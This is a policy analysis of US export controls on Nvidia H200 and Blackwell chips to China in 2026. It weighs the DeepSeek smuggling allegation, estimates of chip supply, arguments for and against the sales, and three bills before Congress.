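In July Chinese officials told leading AI companies that they could buy a limited number of H200s. Each company had to explain how many it wanted and why, and the total might be under 200,000, according to The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026). ByteDance and Tencent each received 10,000 in August, the first sizeable deliveries, according to Moon's *China reportedly allows ByteDance and Tencent to import 10,000 H200 chips* (2026), which cites the Financial Times.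 By TPP, 10,000 H200s equal about 4,400 B200s, which is more computing power than Will DePue estimates DeepSeek needed for V4-Pro.

James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reported that Beijing required most of the H200s the US allowed each company to buy to stay outside the mainland. This was awkward for the buyers, because BIS presumes denial of export licences for a Chinese-owned company's data centre in a country such as Malaysia. Hong Kong suits both governments because it has its own customs border with the mainland and BIS has treated it as part of China since 2020.

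Two unnamed people told Reuters that about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong, waiting for Beijing's approval, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). Under American law those chips were already in China, although they had not yet reached mainland companies that wanted to train models with them.

The figure is hard to square with Nvidia's accounts. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. At an assumed $25,000 each, that is:

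$2.4 billion ÷ $25,000 = 96,000 chips

Six hundred thousand chips would have cost about $15 billion. Sales in earlier quarters can't explain much of the difference if Kessler was right about July. Perhaps Nvidia or its distributors still owned most of the stock, or the two sources overestimated it. The licences partly support a large number. AMD's named approvals total 300,000, which leaves up to about 579,000 for Nvidia by May, and BIS approved more buyers in July.

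On 17 November Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, said without giving a reason that the company had stopped shipping licensed Hopper products to China and had left them out of its forecast. The best public count in early December 2026 is therefore tens of thousands of H200s on the mainland, about 10,000 for each of several large internet companies, and an uncertain but much larger number in Hong Kong.

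### Whether DeepSeek could buy the H200

At the end of January 2026, about three weeks before the official's allegation, Reuters reported that China had conditionally approved DeepSeek's purchase of Nvidia's H200 chips (The Standard, *China conditionally approves DeepSeek to buy Nvidias H200 chips*). Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, had just told reporters that he believed China was still finalising the licence. In July, Chinese officials told a group of companies, again including DeepSeek, that they could buy some H200s.

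A Chinese import approval does not replace an American export licence, and there is no public evidence that BIS granted one for DeepSeek. Press accounts of the released records do not name DeepSeek among the approved buyers. They don't quite rule out a licence, because the companies in the table above account for only 572,000 of the 879,000 chips, and BIS approved others after May. But reporters would probably have mentioned a licence for the company accused of breaking the Blackwell controls.

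DeepSeek remained eligible to apply because BIS had not published DeepSeek's Entity List entry. On the public evidence, DeepSeek might lawfully have received the H200 with a separate licence, but BIS would almost certainly have refused it the B200.

The position of each chip in February 2026, for a sale to a company in China, was as follows:

| Chip | Licence needed? | BIS's review policy | Payment to the US government | Actual sales |
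|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | Yes, under the April 2025 letter to Nvidia | No published policy; BIS had granted licences since August 2025 | 15 per cent of revenue, by informal agreement | About $50 million in the quarter to October 2025 |
| H200 | Yes, under 3A090.a | Case by case for direct exports from the US that met the conditions; otherwise presumption of denial | 25 per cent tariff on import into the US | None delivered under the new policy |
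| B30A | Yes, under 3A090.a, if its reported performance was right | Presumption of denial; the White House had refused it | None arranged | None; Nvidia had not released it |
| B200 and B300 | Yes, under 3A090.a | Presumption of denial | None arranged | No licensed sales known |

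## Whether the allegation counts for or against selling the H200

When the official spoke to Reuters in February 2026, BIS was willing to license H200s for China, but Nvidia had not delivered any. Chris McGuire and Saif Khan, who both worked on President Biden's National Security Council, told Reuters that the news about DeepSeek counted against the sales, for different reasons. The best-known defenders of the sales were David Sacks, a White House adviser, and Jensen Huang, who ran Nvidia until he resigned in November. Their general argument is about competition with Huawei and does not depend on what DeepSeek did.

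### Whether a company that breaks the ban would honour a licence

McGuire's argument, as Reuters quoted it, goes like this:

1. China's leading AI companies are "brazenly violating U.S. export controls".
2. Companies that do this will not comply with conditions that forbid them to use American chips to support the Chinese military.
3. So exporting "any AI chips to China" is dangerous.

In February, the public evidence for the first premise was mostly about DeepSeek, but Will DePue has since found traces of Blackwell in models from DeepSeek and three other Chinese developers. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) says that every leading Chinese model shows such signs, but DePue found that the latest readable models from Alibaba and Tencent, two of the largest approved H200 buyers, matched Hopper. A Blackwell trace could also come from chips rented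 lawfully in Malaysia.

The inference that a company willing to smuggle chips would also break licence conditions is weaker. BIS was almost certain to refuse a licence to send a Blackwell data-centre chip to China, so DeepSeek had no licensed supply there to lose by turning to smugglers. A company with an H200 licence can be refused the next one if it breaks the conditions. That risk only deters a buyer who expects to be able to buy more, though, and by November Beijing was letting in about 10,000 chips per company and Nvidia had stopped shipping.

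The licence records and laboratory tests would help against resale, because BIS would know whom to ask if an H200 from a licensed batch turned up in a weapons laboratory. But the records and tests would do little to enforce the condition McGuire mentions, because a company can run a military job on a chip that never leaves its racks. Buyers have to accept inspections, but the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD) pointed out that Kessler did not tell Congress whether any had taken place.

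A better argument for McGuire's conclusion doesn't depend on the allegation. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 obliges organisations to support the state's intelligence work, so even an honest buyer might have to break the American condition if the government asked.

Huang told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December that Nvidia had argued China's military was unlikely to depend on American technology (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). That may be true, but an army can use chips without depending on them. David Feith, a former Trump administration official who wants tighter controls, cited a Reuters report that two universities close to the Chinese military had bought Super Micro servers. Both universities were already on the Entity List (Feith, 2026, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs*).

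If true, the allegation is a good reason to refuse DeepSeek a licence, but a much weaker reason to refuse one to Tencent. It can't support a conclusion about "any AI chips", which would also cover the H20 and gaming cards.

### What smuggling shows about the shortage

Khan told Reuters that reliance on smuggled Blackwells "underscores their massive shortfall of domestically produced AI chips", and that H200 approvals would therefore be "a lifeline". The inference is that companies would not rely on smuggled chips, which are expensive and risky, if they could get enough good chips at home. Khan also assumes that the United States is better off if Chinese developers stay short of chips, which is the point Sacks and Huang dispute.

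The evidence from 2026 mostly supports Khan about the shortage. Feith cites two estimates of China's supply. The research group Epoch AI estimated that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents were smuggled into China through 2025. The median estimate was about 660,000, or roughly a third of China's total computing power. The Institute for Progress, which opposes the sales, expected Huawei to produce the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 B300s in 2026, compared with 6.89 million from the United States.

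These figures are easier to compare when converted to H200s. An H200 has the same total processing performance (TPP) as an H100, and a B300 has about three and a half times as much.

| Source of chips | Approximate H200-equivalents |
|---|---|
| Smuggled into China through 2025 | 290,000 to 1.6 million (median 660,000) |
| Huawei's expected output in 2026 | 220,000 to 560,000 |
| H200s reportedly stored in Hong Kong, November 2026 | 600,000 |
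| H200s known to have reached the mainland under licence | Tens of thousands |

If 660,000 H100-equivalents is a third of China's total, the country had about 2 million at the end of 2025. The stock in Hong Kong alone would raise that by about 30 per cent, and is more than Huawei was expected to make in a year. That many chips could fairly be called a "lifeline", but Beijing has let in too few for the word to fit.

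Prices also suggest a shortage. A university tender in October 2026 listed two H200 cards at 437,350 yuan each, or roughly $60,000, according to EconoTimes' *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment* (2026). Later that month, a mainland seller quoted about three times the previous year's price for an eight-chip server. But American controls can't be the only cause of these prices, since several hundred thousand H200s were apparently in Hong Kong awaiting Beijing's permission.

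### Whether the controls fail or bind

Both sides cite smuggling as evidence about the controls. If a third of China's computing power was smuggled in, the controls clearly leak. Huang himself told the senators, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." Feith sees the smuggling, and Chinese AI companies' complaints about scarce chips, as signs "of a policy that is biting".

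Feith is right that smuggling is evidence that the controls restrict supply. Nobody would pay for shell companies, dummy servers and couriers to get a chip they could buy directly from Nvidia. The complaints about scarce chips are weaker evidence, since American developers make them too. Neither the smuggling nor the complaints show how much the controls restrict supply, and Epoch AI's highest estimate is more than five times its lowest.

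The answer also depends on what the controls are supposed to prevent. DePue's best estimate is that DeepSeek needed 2,000 to 2,500 Blackwells for V4-Pro. That is about one per cent of the median estimate for smuggled computing power, so border checks would have to be almost perfect to stop one company from training one leading model. It is much harder to smuggle enough chips to run those models for hundreds of millions of people, or to let a dozen companies experiment as freely as their American rivals. If true, the DeepSeek allegation shows that the controls failed to stop one company from training a leading model, but it is little evidence of whether they can prevent use or experimentation on that larger scale.

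### Would lawful H200s replace smuggled Blackwells?

A defender of the sales could accept everything Khan says about the shortage and still argue that a company with enough lawful H200s would stop dealing with smugglers. Buying lawfully would give it a warranty and technical support, without the risk of prosecution.

Legal H200 sales could plausibly reduce the smuggling of Hopper chips. The ring in Operation Gatekeeper dealt in H100s and H200s, and it would have lost much of its business if buyers could have bought H200s lawfully at a normal price. Legal sales are less likely to reduce the smuggling of Blackwells. A B200 has more than twice the H200's computing power, and the racks that hold the GB200 and GB300 connect 72 chips closely enough to work on one very large model. A developer who wants those capabilities for training would still want them even if it had plenty of H200s.

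Legal chips replace smuggled ones only if buyers have a limit on how many they want, and in 2026 Chinese companies were nowhere near it. Suppliers applied to sell 3.4 million Nvidia and AMD chips to China, nearly four times what BIS had approved by May. FDD therefore seems right that legal sales "supplement" smuggling. These sales might reduce smugglers' profits somewhat, and the price of a smuggled H200 would probably fall first, but most of the legal chips would add to China's total.

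Nobody has been able to test this properly, because Beijing has admitted so few H200s.

### Selling chips to weaken Huawei

Sacks and Huang argue that shipping advanced chips to China discourages competitors such as Huawei from redoubling their efforts to catch up with Nvidia and AMD. Spelled out, the argument needs four premises:

1. Chinese developers who can't get American chips will buy Huawei's and write their software for them.
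2. That custom gives Huawei the money and the motive to catch up.
3. If Nvidia can sell the H200 in China, developers will buy it and stay with American technology.
4. A stronger Huawei would cost the United States more than the extra computing power in Chinese hands.

This argument is about more than one year's sales because most AI developers write their programs for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, and moving a large body of code to another company's chips takes a lot of engineering. Once developers have made the move, Nvidia may not get them back. Huang told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in April that "to concede that market" would be a disservice to the United States, according to Technopolis News.

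DeepSeek's behaviour supports the premise that developers will turn to Huawei. It tuned V4 for Huawei's chips and reportedly plans to train its next model on them. It also seems to have used Blackwells in the meantime, so the shortage pushed it towards both Huawei and restricted Nvidia chips.

The premise that Huawei needs the business is weaker in 2026. DeepSeek's founder reportedly told investors that he didn't expect Huawei's training chips before the fourth quarter. A manufacturer with customers waiting loses little when some of them buy elsewhere. Huawei is limited by how many good chips it can make, and Feith argues that controls on chipmaking equipment are the main constraint on its output. Future demand matters more, because it affects how many factories Chinese companies build, but Beijing can guarantee Huawei that demand by keeping Nvidia out.

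The United States allowed H200 sales for most of 2026, but the Chinese government rejected most of the chips. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, told Technopolis News that Beijing would rather build demand for its own chip industry than keep relying on better Nvidia hardware. Feith suggests other reasons, including that some in Beijing may have been holding out for Blackwells or already getting better chips through smuggling and rentals.

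Sacks and Huang could fairly reply that Beijing blocked the H200 because sales would hurt Huawei. Otherwise, the Chinese government would have had little reason to keep out chips that its own companies badly wanted. But even if sales would hurt Huawei, they can't make China dependent on American chips while the Chinese government decides how many come in. It can admit enough to get its developers through a shortage, then stop when Huawei is ready. FDD calls the purchases "a reversible measure" for this reason.

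Feith also points out that China came to lead in high-speed rail, solar panels, batteries and electric vehicles without comparable American export controls to provoke it. "Reducing controls would not prevent Chinese indigenization," he told the senators, "it would subsidize it." The examples show that Beijing pursues self-sufficiency even without export controls, but they don't rule out that the controls made it try harder with chips, which they probably did.

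The comparison in the last premise is the hardest part of the argument to test. Feith thinks it is a mistake to measure success by Nvidia's share of the Chinese market, because Chinese companies could use the chips to build better models and cloud services and sell those to other countries. American cloud and AI companies would then lose business, which would offset some of Nvidia's gain. Huang has an obvious interest in measuring success by chip sales, though this doesn't make him wrong.

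Khan's argument is the strongest of the three, given the evidence from 2026. But it supports limiting the number of H200s more clearly than a total ban, since a few tens of thousands of chips relieve very little of the shortage he describes.

### China's objection to the controls

The Chinese government objects to the controls whether or not anyone broke them. When Reuters asked about DeepSeek, its embassy in Washington said it opposed "drawing ideological lines" and "overstretching the concept of national security". In July, when senators moved three China-focused export control measures into the annual defence bill, Beijing called American chip curbs a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

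The complaint about national security has some force, since the licence requirement applies to a company that makes chatbots just as it does to an army. The United States answers that the same chip can serve both and that nobody can check from outside which it is serving. That is a reasonable argument for a ban, but it is hard to reconcile with the H200 arrangement, because a 25 per cent tariff does not make the chips any less dangerous to American security. If they are not dangerous, the security case for restricting them was already weak.

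China's complaint about supply chains is less persuasive because China has itself restricted rare earth exports and kept H200s out of its market. It could answer that it restricted rare earths in response to American measures, and that declining to import a product is different from stopping others from buying it.

### Three bills in Congress

BIS could allow Blackwell sales to China tomorrow by publishing a rule, and some members of Congress want to take that choice away.

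**The GAIN AI Act** would have required chipmakers to fill all outstanding American orders before selling to China and barred them from offering foreign buyers a better price, according to Washington Technology's *AI export control bill passes Senate as NDAA amendment* (2025). Because American companies were already waiting for Nvidia's best chips, this would have worked much like a ban on sales to China. Opponents played down the risk of shortages at home and argued that excessive controls would drive America's partners to rival suppliers, according to Mondaq. The Senate passed the measure in October 2025 as part of its version of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill, but the House version had nothing similar and negotiators dropped it that December. Part of the idea survives in BIS's condition that H200 exports must not delay American orders, though BIS can remove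 that condition at any time.

**The SAFE Chips Act** would require the Commerce Department, for 30 months, to refuse licences for any chip more powerful than those China could already get. That would have ruled out the H200 as well as Blackwell. Senators Pete Ricketts, a Republican, and Chris Coons, a Democrat, introduced the bill on 4 December 2025, four days before President Trump announced the H200 sales. Congress has not passed it, and it is not among the three chip bills that congressional leaders have chosen for this year's NDAA.

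**The AI OVERWATCH Act** is one of those three, and has come closest to becoming law. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version by 42 votes to 2 on 21 January 2026, according to Lawfare. Senator Jim Banks, a Republican who had earlier sponsored the GAIN AI Act, introduced a Senate version on 30 April. AIP's *AI OVERWATCH Act of 2026* (2026) lists two Republican and three Democratic co-sponsors for it. In July it went into the Senate's NDAA, and Banks presented it as writing Trump's own policy into law, according to his office's *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026).

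The bill would prohibit sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). BIS could still license weaker advanced chips such as the H200, but the Commerce Department would first have to provide certain certifications and give Congress 30 days' notice, according to *S. 4456, AI OVERWATCH Act* (FDD Action, 2026). The bill would also speed up exports to allies.

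The notice period gives Congress less power than it seems to. Since the Supreme Court's decision in *INS v. Chadha* (1983), Congress can block an executive decision of this kind only by passing a measure that the president can veto. Congress has long had a similar procedure for arms sales and has never used it to stop one. The 18-month prohibition is much stronger, because BIS could not lift it by publishing a rule.

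None of these bills would make the chips in the DeepSeek allegation more unlawful than they already were. The Chip Security Act, also in the package, comes closer to addressing the problem because it includes location checks. Nvidia has started to do some of this checking itself. On 30 November it said that companies outside the United States renting out its chips would have to install its tracking software, Fleet Intelligence.

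*China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (Mills, 2026) reports that the two companies were lobbying the administration in September to remove or soften the chip provisions. *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (Political Wire, 2026) reports that Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, first backed the measures on 3 December. Faisal reports that his was the last approval congressional leaders needed to include them. At the hearing that day, Banks reminded Huang that Nvidia had spent $5 million lobbying against the GAIN AI Act, "and now you're saying you're for it?" As of 4 December, leaders had not released the final text of the NDAA, which both chambers still had to pass and the president had to sign.
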